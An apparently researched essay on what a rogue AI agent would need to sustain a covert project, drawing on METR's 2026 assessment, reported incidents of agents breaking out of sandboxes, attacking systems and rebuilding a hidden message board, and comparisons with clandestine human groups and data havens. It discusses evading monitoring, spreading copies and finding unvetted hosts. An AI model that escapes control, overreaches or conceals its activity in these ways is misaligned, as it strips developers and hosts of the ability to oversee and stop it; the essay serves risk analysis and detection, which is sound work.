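# What a rogue AI agent would need to sustain a long covert project

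## Rogue AI agents and the problem of lasting unnoticed

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that pursues its own goals outside the control of its developer and operator. Until 2026, such agents appeared mostly in research papers and fiction. That summer, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems, and in some cases real people, on the open internet. A covert project is sustained work towards a goal that depends on others not noticing the work. There is still no public record of a rogue agent running one for months or years, which would take much more than escaping control.

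### What an agent runs on

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it choose the next step. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* describes this as a loop of "Ask", "Act" and "Report", in which a program prompts the model for a step, carries it out, reports the result back and prompts it again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to take actions that directly change their surroundings and any other systems they are linked to.

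The model inside the loop is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds that file can run the model on suitable hardware. Engineers call running a model to get answers or actions inference, and they call the process that produces the weights training. Both use compute, the processing power of (mostly specialised) chips. Every turn of the loop requires more inference, so an agent trying to stay unnoticed must still use compute to get work done. Careful reasoning also uses more compute than quick answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the recent progress to letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer, with the largest gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

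Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access, while others publish them. The Singapore Consensus puts these open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Unless somebody steals the weights, an agent built on a closed model depends on servers that its developer or a licensed host controls, whereas one built on an open-weight model can run wherever there are enough chips.

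### What counts as going rogue

The phrase "its own ends" means only that the agent's behaviour keeps serving some goal that neither its developer nor its operator chose, and it does not have to imply that the agent has an inner life. The related term "rogue deployment" comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), where it means a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a donation-funded organisation that tests the most advanced AI models.

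Regulators more often speak of loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, uses the term for humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has a narrower definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts. It covers only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly ...". This definition requires persistence, so it excludes a rogue deployment that a company can end by switching off a few servers.

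*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme, proposed by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, that rates severity and persistence separately. Severity measures how many people an episode affects and how badly, and persistence measures how hard its consequences are to interrupt. Stix and colleagues call an episode low on both scales a deviation. A severe episode is bounded loss of control if it is easily interrupted and strict loss of control if it is hard to interrupt. They don't name the remaining combination, low severity with high persistence, which would probably describe a quiet covert project for most of its duration.

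Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts the field differently, by what the agent does. Sourbut wrote in October for general readers, out of concern that people were talking past each other and would overreact to some dangers while neglecting others. Two of the four types have already happened:

- **Breaking in** is unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whether by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it every day, at a cost that Sourbut puts in the trillions of dollars a year and still considers largely manageable.
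- **Breaking out** is leaving the closed environment, or sandbox, in which the developer or tester meant to keep the agent. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved both.
- **Full escape** remains hypothetical. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described something like it in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026): the agent runs on outside hardware, and nobody can turn it off, because it pays its own way or because the people paying do not know it is there.
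- **Insider infiltration** is hypothetical too. As the name suggests, the agent would stay inside an organisation that takes it for a loyal worker.

Sourbut thinks the two hypothetical types may be close. The experimental evidence is thin, at least for the part of full escape in which an agent copies itself elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They found two studies on autonomous replication, with conflicting results, and rated the evidence "speculative". They rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, which is old for this field. Uuk and colleagues also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions,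 so the evidence could stay weak even if the ability became real.

### Starting is easier than lasting

A covert project has to stay hidden every week that it runs, so small risks of discovery add up. If a project had a 2 per cent chance of being discovered each week, a figure chosen only for illustration, its chance of staying hidden would be about 35 per cent over one year (0.98^52) and about 12 per cent over two. The real weekly risk would change over time, since both the agent's concealment and the methods used to detect it may improve.

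METR's pilot is the most direct public attempt to judge how far AI agents could get on each count. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, organised around means, motive and opportunity.

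It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that a robust deployment would have had to reach significant scale while staying hidden from an active company investigation, or survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents could do neither. This fits their uneven abilities. On software work where progress is easy to check, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were markedly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

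METR ruled out a large deployment that could withstand an active investigation, but this leaves open how long a small one might last in a company with no reason to investigate. Inside an AI developer, one organisation owns the machines and can search all of them. If an agent were spread over rented servers in several countries, no single investigator would have that kind of view, though the agent would have to find and pay for those servers itself.

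METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months", and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR had not published a second Frontier Risk Report by early December 2026, and its other publications that autumn were narrower in scope. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one company's account of misalignment in its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later and drew on much fuller access. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving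 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that publicly available models were quickly improving at skills relevant to AI research and that these improvements were getting harder to measure. None of these publications replaces the pilot's judgement about rogue deployments across four companies, which concerns models that are now about nine months old.

### How far a voluntary exercise can go

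METR disclosed that any company could leave the pilot silently any time before it approved the release of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. Participants could also redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement.

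METR also depends on good relations with the companies it assesses, and it acknowledged that this had shaped its choices. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions. The pilot was stricter than earlier arrangements in one respect, since the companies received a courtesy draft of the industry-level report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal risk report alone, under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

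Lists of incidents may be incomplete because of selective disclosure, but also because a successful covert project would go undetected. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The lack of a known long-running case is therefore some evidence that none exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people have looked.

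### The dispute over the word

The word "rogue" has entered official language, though many people who follow the subject wish it hadn't. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September 2026 titled *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*, for which METR's president wrote *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), called the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for great clickbait headlines but obscures many important issues. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, thinks the word lets companies such as OpenAI avoid responsibility, since OpenAI does not appear to have barred its agents from outside servers. Newport considers it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent powerful hacking tools and let it run unwatched for days. Vishal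 Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told ABC News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax.

The critics have a good case about the incidents so far, and METR's evidence on motive supports it. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to look as if they had, but it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios taking egregious action to gain long-term power. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with the critics that the summer's events are primarily a security issue and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They disagree with the critics about what comes next, because they consider controlling more capable agents an unsolved problem. They also describe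 the "rogue" agents of 2026 as far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces, which fits METR's finding about stealth.

The criticism is mostly about blame, though, and the practical requirements are the same whoever is at fault. An agent that ends up on rented servers because of a carelessly written instruction needs chips and money, and needs to go unnoticed, just as an agent pursuing its own plan does. The company renting out the servers sees a customer and a bill either way. Motive does affect how long an agent continues. An agent that cheats to pass a test has little reason to carry on after the test. A covert project lasting years therefore requires an agent that holds to one goal long after its assigned task has ended, and the published incidents do not show this.

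### Five requirements

If such an agent existed, it would need five things, and the armed and criminal groups that have done engineering in secret needed close equivalents. The first is compute, because every step the agent takes requires inference on somebody's chips. The second is money to pay for those chips and the project's other expenses, along with a way to move it without attracting questions. The third is expertise, including the tacit kind that people learn by practice and can't get from written instructions. The fourth is operational security, which means the habits and arrangements that keep others from noticing the activity or tracing it to its source. The fifth is maintenance, because hardware fails, software ages and accounts lapse, and somebody or something has to fix these problems for as long as the project runs.

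## What secret engineering by armed and criminal groups can teach

Most of the evidence about what a long covert project needs comes from people, not AI agents. Clandestine groups, meaning non-state armed, criminal or extremist organisations that must hide their work from the authorities, have built weapons, tunnels and supply networks while police and armies were looking for them. Outsiders mostly see what these groups use in attacks. The work behind it is harder to observe, and few researchers have compared it across groups.

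### The "Designing Danger" studies

One such comparison is *Designing Danger* (2016), a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Security*. START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, ran the project with support from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons. Ackerman (2016), who directed START's work on unconventional weapons and technology, explained in the introduction why the project was needed. Analysts who want to know whether a group could exploit a new technology have to judge both its desire and its ability to carry out complex engineering, but they had little to base that judgement on because hardly anyone had compared such efforts systematically across groups, technologies and periods.

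Ackerman uses the term "complex engineering effort" broadly. The six cases are the Provisional IRA's mortars, Hamas's tunnels, A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, the submarines of the Colombian guerrilla army FARC, the chemical and nuclear programmes of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and the radio network of the Zetas, a Mexican crime syndicate. Some groups made weapons, while others dug tunnels, built boats or organised a trade in existing designs. All the projects were too large for one person to finish in a few days.

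The case studies each examine why the group decided to build, how it carried out the decision, and what determined the result. In *Digging Into Israel*, for instance, Watkins and James (2016) asked why Hamas dug tunnels, what enabled it to, and how well the tunnels served it against the Israeli army. For a covert project, it matters just as much how the work stayed hidden and how it was discovered, and the IRA, Hamas and Khan cases differ a good deal on this.

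### The Provisional IRA's workshops

The Provisional IRA formed in late 1969 and fought British rule in Northern Ireland until 1997. It developed its own mortars for almost all of that time. *The Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Development of Mortars* (Ackerman, 2016) traces the programme to a tactical need and attributes its success to good organisational practice and access to materials, expertise and places to work. Engineering was a permanent function in the IRA, whose leadership included a director of engineering alongside a quartermaster general.

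The IRA made no secret of its mortars. It fired them at police stations and army bases, and each attack gave the security forces new evidence of what its engineers could do. It had to hide only the people, stores and workshops behind the weapons. A rogue agent that wanted to go completely unnoticed would also have to hide its results, which is harder.

### Hamas's tunnels

Watkins and James report that by the end of the war in the summer of 2014, the Israeli army claimed to have found and destroyed more than 30 tunnels running from Gaza into Israel. SOFREP, a military news site, puts the army's count at 32 tunnels, only 14 of which crossed the border. *Notes From the Underground*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, calls the discovery of the network perhaps the most surprising development of the war. Israel already knew that Hamas dug tunnels, since militants had used one in 2006 to capture the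 soldier Gilad Shalit, but it was surprised by how far the work had gone.

Hamas started its tunnels in territory it governed, where Israel had no police to inspect the sites, and it had people who knew how to dig. *Hamas' terror tunnels*, published by the Israeli government, a party to the conflict, describes know-how carried over from the smuggling tunnels under the Egyptian border. It reports that one attack tunnel took a year or more to build and required large amounts of money, labour and supplies.

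Detection later improved. SOFREP reports that the Israeli army found a kilometre-long tunnel while Hamas was still building it, and calls this a technological breakthrough. Better detection can therefore expose a hiding place that has been safe for years, even if the people using it make no mistakes.

### How investigators uncovered the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, whom many regard as the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network* (MacCalman, 2016) describes a business that prospered through the 1980s and 1990s. It had links to middlemen and companies in more than 20 countries and charged from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars.

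The network spread its work widely. Dawn reported that Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said one country might design a component, another make it, a third ship it and a fourth assemble it for use in a fifth. Investigators in Libya later identified roughly half a dozen key workshops, which the network had picked for the parts they could make. A supplier could therefore plausibly see little more than an order for machined metal.

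Khan also had official cover. Christopher Clary's master's thesis, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised, traces the enterprise to part of the purchasing network that Pakistan had used in the 1970s and 1980s. A later report on Khan, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists discussed, concluded that he acted partly for the state and partly for himself, and that the balance varied with the circumstances. It faulted the Pakistani government for not knowing what he was doing, though the Bulletin suggests that Pakistan's leaders may have chosen not to ask.

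The growth of Khan's network helped to expose him. In the mid-1990s Libya placed a huge order, and the network expanded to meet it. openDemocracy lists this expansion among the things that alerted the CIA and Britain's MI6 to how dangerous Khan was. The CIA then penetrated the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for him, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, a brief on a press report. In August 2003, satellites tracked five containers of those parts to Dubai, where they were loaded onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. Western governments had the ship diverted to Italy and seized the parts that October.

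The network collapsed within months. The journalist Gordon Corera told the Carnegie Council (2006) that the CIA's director, George Tenet, had confronted Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, with the details in a New York hotel room. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, which directly implicated Khan. At the end of January a call from the US secretary of state to Musharraf signalled the end of Khan's career, and Pakistan arrested him on 31 January 2004.

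MacCalman credits the exposure largely to years of intelligence gathering by the United States and Britain. The exposure was still incomplete, as prosecutors have convicted very few members of the network. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, noted that key questions about the network's customers and inner workings remained unanswered a year and a half after the arrest.

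### Ackerman's hypotheses

The special issue closes with Ackerman's *Comparative analysis of VNSA complex engineering efforts* (2016). VNSA stands for "violent non-state actor", Ackerman's term for such groups. Ackerman finds that at least some of them can do impressive engineering while security forces hunt them, though success is far from guaranteed.

According to START's summary, groups are most likely to take up engineering when their strategic or tactical surroundings change in a way their existing technology cannot handle, and they cannot get the technology they need from outside. START considers this arguably a key driver for the IRA, FARC and the Zetas, which make up half the sample. It fits Khan less well, since he was a seller with a state programme behind him.

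If the same holds for AI agents, an agent would rent or buy what it needed for as long as anyone would serve it, and outsiders would be most likely to encounter it as a customer. Being refused service has pushed human groups into building things themselves, and it could do the same to an agent. But it is hard to see how an agent could secretly make its own advanced chips, so refusing to supply it with compute might work.

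Ackerman also lists five traits of the groups that are most likely to attempt complex engineering and to succeed at it:

- They have a penchant for taking risks.
- They are willing and able to commit substantial resources for a long time.
- They can do research and development in a specialised unit, somewhere relatively secure.
- They tend to persevere after setbacks.
- They have the necessary expertise or can acquire it relatively easily.

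Ackerman offers all of this as hypotheses. He says many could serve as warning signs that a group is planning or doing such work, but only if further research confirms them. There seems to have been little follow-up, since a university record of the closing article shows only seven citations in Scopus, an academic database.

### From the groups' needs to an agent's

Three of Ackerman's traits correspond directly to things a rogue agent would need. It would need money in place of the groups' sustained resources, compute in place of their specialised unit in a secure location, and the same kind of trait in expertise. Operational security is not on his list, probably because every group in the sample had to hide, so secrecy could not explain why some did better than others. Maintenance is not on the list either, but the need for it can be inferred from how long the projects lasted and from systems,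 such as the Zetas' radio network, that had to keep working once built.

| Requirement | In the human cases | For a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A secure place to work, such as an IRA workshop or the ground under Gaza | Chips whose owner does not look closely at what they run |
| Money | A year or more of labour and supplies for one Hamas tunnel | Payment for servers, services and any human help |
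| Expertise | Tunnelling skills from smuggling; centrifuge knowledge from Pakistan's state programme | What the model can already do, plus practical skill from elsewhere |
| Operational security | Khan's orders, spread over several countries | Activity that gives hosts, banks and investigators no reason to ask questions |
| Maintenance | Mortar development through most of the IRA's campaign | Replacing failed machines, ageing software and lapsed accounts |

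Compute matters more to an agent than a workshop does to an armed or criminal group. If police raid a workshop, engineers who were away can start again somewhere else. An agent runs on the same chips it uses for its engineering work, so if it loses them, it can no longer think or build.

The Khan case also shows why money cannot simply replace expertise. Iran had a state's budget and its own engineers. It paid around $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs, openDemocracy reports, but then struggled to buy the parts and build the machines itself. In 1993 it went back to the network for machines and parts. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) thought it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network's help.

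The table omits perseverance and an appetite for risk because they are dispositions, which nobody supplies. Whether an AI agent would hold to one goal for years depends on its training and can't be inferred from these cases.

A separate comparison produced a similar list. In *Shadow orders*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Bastrup-Birk (2026) studied the 'Ndrangheta (the Calabrian mafia), al Qaeda's core organisation and FARC, and sorted their "levers of power" into violence, transport and logistics, finance and money laundering, communication and propaganda, intelligence and operational security, and expertise from inside or outside the group. Finance, operational security and expertise closely match the requirements here, and logistics overlaps with them. Propaganda does not, because a covert project, unlike a terrorist group, can do without an audience. A rogue agent can therefore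 avoid one of the most common ways armed groups draw attention to themselves.

### What six known cases leave out

Outsiders eventually learned about every case in the special issue, which biases the sample in two ways. It leaves out groups that were never discovered, so it may make secret engineering look easier to detect than it is. It also leaves out most groups that failed early, such as those that gave up after a month or whose only engineer was arrested in the first week, so the work looks easier than it is.

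Nobody knows how large either gap is. A 2007 paper from BASIC, a security think tank, is titled *Other unknown smuggling networks evidently exist*. *AQ Khan Redux*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, observes that there has been no proliferation network quite like Khan's in the past two decades. The lack of known cases could mean that no comparable network exists or that nobody has found one.

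Six cases are also too few to test five traits, which can combine in 32 ways if a group either has or lacks each one. Some of the traits are hard to judge in advance. Perseverance, for example, is easiest to see in a group that has already got through its setbacks, because groups that quit early rarely become case studies. A proper test would need to include groups that failed despite having the traits and groups that succeeded without them.

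Success in these studies also differs from success in a covert project. Ackerman's hypotheses concern whether a group can build something that works, while a covert project must also stay unnoticed. The same trait could help with one and hurt the other. Khan's willingness to take Libya's order, for example, helped his business but made it harder to keep secret. An agent willing to take large risks might likewise get further with its project but be discovered sooner.

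### Territory and protection

These cases are hard to apply to AI mainly because most of the groups could work in places where the authorities could not easily go, or did not want to. Hamas governed Gaza, FARC held parts of the Colombian countryside, and the IRA had sympathisers on both sides of the Irish border. Khan had the backing of the Pakistani state. Their longevity is therefore weak evidence that careful habits alone can keep a project hidden.

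*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares rogue AI agents with rogue states instead. It notes that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that a sufficiently advanced agent could copy these methods and spread itself across scattered data centres. The methods might work for an agent, but it would lack the protection of a state. North Korea's hackers work for a government with its own territory and army, so no foreign police force can come and switch off their computers. If an agent runs on rented servers, the owner can shut them down.

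So the lack of territory is a serious handicap for an agent that has escaped, but less so for one still inside an organisation that trusts it. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, studied how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control, and interviewed 14 experts in security, investigations and AI. In one of their two scenarios, an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed goes beyond what its operators intended. They argue that AI systems already have the abilities this requires, but still lack some of the abilities needed for the other scenario, in which an agent escapes and gathers resources. Khan is probably the nearest human parallel to the insider. He began with a real job, authority and purchasing network, and his superiors had reasons not to look closely.

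### Where an AI agent differs from a group

Methods for studying hidden adversaries assume that the adversary is human. Bollinger and colleagues adapted a framework that analysts use to profile hackers, and found that a rogue agent would violate the framework's assumptions about human motives, timescales and the limits of human minds and organisations. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) identifies the same gap in defence planning, which covers states and human groups but not a powerful AI acting on its own. Some of the differences between a rogue agent and a human adversary would help the agent, though others would hinder it.

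An agent's most obvious advantage over these groups is that it can be copied. A group that loses its best engineer may never replace them, but an agent's skills survive as long as one copy of its weights does. Copies can also work in parallel, and Bollinger and colleagues note that an agent's capability grows with its compute, which could help it acquire more. But copies make a project easier to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that each site where a copy runs has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered in a year. One site then has a 95 per cent chance of staying hidden for the year, but ten independent sites have only about a 60 per cent chance of all staying hidden (0.95^10).

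Copying itself to many sites helps an agent survive much more than it helps it stay secret. Investigators would almost never find all of ten independent sites, but the sites would not be independent in practice, because copies of the same agent tend to behave alike. Bollinger and colleagues rate "statistical fingerprinting", a search for shared habits such as preferred hosting companies or quirks of language, as a moderately feasible way to detect agents.

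Speed helps mainly with work done entirely on computers. An agent can write and test software around the clock, but it cannot speed up a delivery or a bank's approval of an account. Constant activity might also give the agent away, but Bollinger and colleagues consider it a poor signal for investigators because an agent could easily imitate human working hours, although it would then lose part of the advantage of being fast.

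An agent's greatest advantage in keeping secrets is probably that it needs no wages and has no family or grudges. Members of a human group need food and pay, and any of them might inform on the rest. The CIA got into Khan's supply chain through a factory where people worked, and an agent working alone offers no such way in. Bollinger and colleagues write that investigators cannot interview a rogue AI or debrief its associates. Investigators can, however, trace which laboratory built it, how it was trained and which organisation deployed it. This is easiest early on and becomes harder as the agent moves to infrastructure of its own.

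Having no body, however, is a disadvantage. An agent cannot pick up a package, replace a disk or appear in person at a counter, so any physical step needs a person or a robot. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could soon plan and coordinate crimes by hiring people for particular tasks, much as the mastermind in a heist film assembles a crew and tells each member only what they need to know. Each person hired is a possible witness, a risk that an agent without employees avoids.

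A rogue agent's lack of a legal identity makes ordinary commerce harder for it and gives banks and hosting companies a natural point at which to check identity. A human fugitive at least starts with a name and papers. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), agents without a legal sponsor cannot use traditional financial services or enter binding agreements, and even a shell company or trust leaves them dependent on human directors or beneficiaries. *AI Identity* (2026) likewise describes an agent's identity as something a person or organisation delegates to it.

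But the same gap makes an agent harder to identify afterwards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh, who observe that no infrastructure yet exists for identifying and registering AI agents. One remedy they describe is to tie each agent to a legally responsible human. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls connecting an AI's actions to a human principal the "thin" problem of AI identity, and argues that legal scholars have sometimes underestimated its difficulty. Agents without a registered owner are already common, so lacking one would not make a rogue agent stand out.

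Finally, an agent stops when its hardware stops. Members of a clandestine group can scatter after a raid, live quietly for a year and meet again. A copy of the weights on a disk can also wait, but a person or another running copy has to notice that the danger has passed, rent a server and start it. An agent can cut its activity to very little, but to keep control of its project, it needs at least one copy running on a machine that belongs to someone.

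## Compute and the places where an agent could run

A rogue agent needs compute whenever its project is active, because it can plan, act and watch for trouble only while a chip is running the model. It could put much of the rest of the project on hold. It could spend no money for a while, put off repairs and hire nobody, and the expertise stored in its weights needs no upkeep. But it can't save compute for later, because unused chip time is lost. An active project therefore always depends on a machine somewhere that has an owner, a power supply and usually a bill.

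### How much hardware one copy needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory attached to the AI chips, so the size of the weights determines the minimum hardware. That size is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) lists the hardware needed for several open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs two.

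| Model | Hardware for one running copy | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | One A100 chip, at $1–2 an hour | Part of one server |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, open-weight | Two H100 chips, at $5–8 an hour | Part of one server |
| Kimi K2 (2025), open-weight, a trillion parameters | Sixteen H200 chips, by its developer's instructions for long inputs | Two servers |
| Leading closed models | Undisclosed | At least a server, probably more |

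People disagree about the last row. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the smartest current models "require massive data centers just to run them" and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. That is true of a service with millions of users, but less clearly true of a single copy. Companies fill data centres with chips mainly because so many people use a model at once. One copy of a leading model probably needs between a server and a few racks, though nobody outside the companies can confirm this. Air and colleagues say only that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware than the ones they ran.

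The number of agents is a poor guide to how many chips they run on, because a server can work on many conversations at the same time. Dozens of agents may share one copy of the weights, each running more slowly than it would alone.

A small deployment's power use is also easy to overlook in a large data centre. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of about 10 kilowatts, roughly the average draw of eight American homes. A landlord might well notice that load in a flat, but it is far too small to stand out on the electricity bill of a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts.

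### Who could notice, host by host

Published discussions of escaped or unauthorised agents mention four kinds of host: the developer's own machines, rented cloud servers, compromised machines, and hardware that the agent or an accomplice owns. Different people could notice the agent on each kind of host.

An agent starts on **the developer's own machines**, and it may have reasons to use more of them than it should. Wiblin, a podcaster who discussed METR's pilot report, attributes the motive to training, in which developers reward models for being very aggressive about solving a problem or convincing people that they have solved it. More compute can help with either.

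The developer's security staff are best placed to spot a rogue agent because the company owns both the machines and the logs, but they still have to check them. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) gives a timeline of the OpenAI incident, in which an agent in training first attacked a shared internal system on 8 May. Other agents were soon using that system as a message board. OpenAI discovered this eight weeks later, on 4 July, after the agents had used the system so heavily that it failed. OpenAI cleared the board, but the agents re-established it within days, and OpenAI detected the next stage on 19 July.

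Afterwards OpenAI added monitoring of its models' written reasoning. If a human doesn't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes, the activity shuts down automatically, according to *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio. Ordinary network security can matter as much as this kind of monitoring. *The Fugitive Model*, a Global Drafts essay on a case at Alibaba, stresses that a firewall alerted the security team to an agent's misuse of training chips before the AI researchers knew anything was wrong.

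**Rented cloud servers** give the cloud company a partial view of what an agent is doing. The company knows which account is paying, how busy the chips are and how much data moves in and out. It usually doesn't know what the chips are calculating, and its best customers insist on that privacy. Nanos and colleagues report that the leading AI laboratories rent whole machines and generally limit the cloud company to read-only access. This protects a laboratory's weights from a careless or dishonest host, but it would also make it harder for an honest host to detect an agent. If the agent uses somebody else's closed model, the AI company running that model can also see the content of the agent's calls, so some researchers would look there first.

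**Compromised machines** belong to people who have not agreed to host an agent and have good reason to object if they find one. An administrator can see a newly busy AI chip or a transfer of a hundred gigabytes, though Air and colleagues caution that ordinary AI work produces the same signals. They also cite the security company Mandiant, which put the median time for an organisation to detect an intrusion at 10 days. That is a long time for an agent that works in minutes, but a covert project has to last for months. Half of intrusions go unnoticed for longer than the median, but an agent could not know in advance whether its own would be one of them.

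**Owned hardware** involves no hosting company. Once somebody has installed the machine, hardly anyone outside can tell what it runs, but the chip dealer, customs office, landlord or power company might notice something earlier or indirectly. A person would have to buy the machine, sign for it and plug it in, and would know it exists even if they didn't know its purpose.

These people notice unpaid bills, complaints, faults and odd traffic, but none of them is looking for a rogue agent in particular. A host that chose to ignore all of those signs would be much more useful to a covert project, and people have tried several times to build one.

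### Data havens and compute havens

A data haven is a place where people can store or publish information beyond the reach of governments. The term comes from science fiction. Bruce Sterling's novel *Islands in the Net* (1988) features pirate data havens in small states. A compute haven would be a place where large computations can run without the host or the state asking what they are.

A data haven can fit in a cupboard because a disk holding banned documents uses hardly any power, but a sizeable compute haven needs a steady supply of advanced chips, megawatts of electricity, cooling and engineers. Other states can see these things from outside and can refuse to supply some of them.

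Global Drafts uses the term in a stronger, legal sense. It describes a scenario in which countries compete for investment by passing laws that let autonomous agents own property and make contracts. Switching off an agent on a foreign server would then be a diplomatic incident. No state has passed such a law. The closest sign of official interest the essay cites is a 2025 paper in which the UK's Law Commission raised legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option", but said that current systems may not yet warrant it. An agent would hardly need such a law, since a host that didn't vet its customers would be enough, and a few such hosts have existed.

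### HavenCo on Sealand

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs tried to build a data haven on Sealand, a Second World War anti-aircraft platform about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality, but no country recognised it. Their company, HavenCo, promised to host almost anything except child abuse material, spam and hacking.

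It never became much of a business. It didn't get the planned high-capacity link to the mainland, its machine rooms stayed mostly empty, and most of its few customers were online casinos. The founders then fell out with the Bates family, who ruled Sealand. Ryan Lackey, the co-founder who spent longest on the platform, wanted to stream films without the studios' permission, and the family refused. Lackey left in 2002, the family took over the company, and its website disappeared in 2008.

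James Grimmelmann, a legal scholar who wrote the fullest account of HavenCo in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), thinks the company failed because it had too little law. HavenCo wanted to escape other countries' courts, but it needed some authority to protect it from Sealand itself. No such authority existed, so HavenCo had nobody to appeal to when the Bates family changed its mind.

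A lawless haven would protect an agent from foreign police, but the agent would have the same problem there, and probably a worse one, because it would depend on its host. The host could copy its weights, raise the price or betray it to the highest bidder, and the agent would have little legal recourse.

### The CyberBunker

The operators of the CyberBunker in Germany relied on physical protection and discretion. In 2013, Herman Johan Xennt, a Dutch businessman who had earlier run a similar operation from a bunker in the Netherlands, bought a former military bunker with several underground floors in the town of Traben-Trarbach. His company rented out servers there and made a selling point of not asking what customers did with them. The customers included Wall Street Market, one of the largest illegal marketplaces on the dark web.

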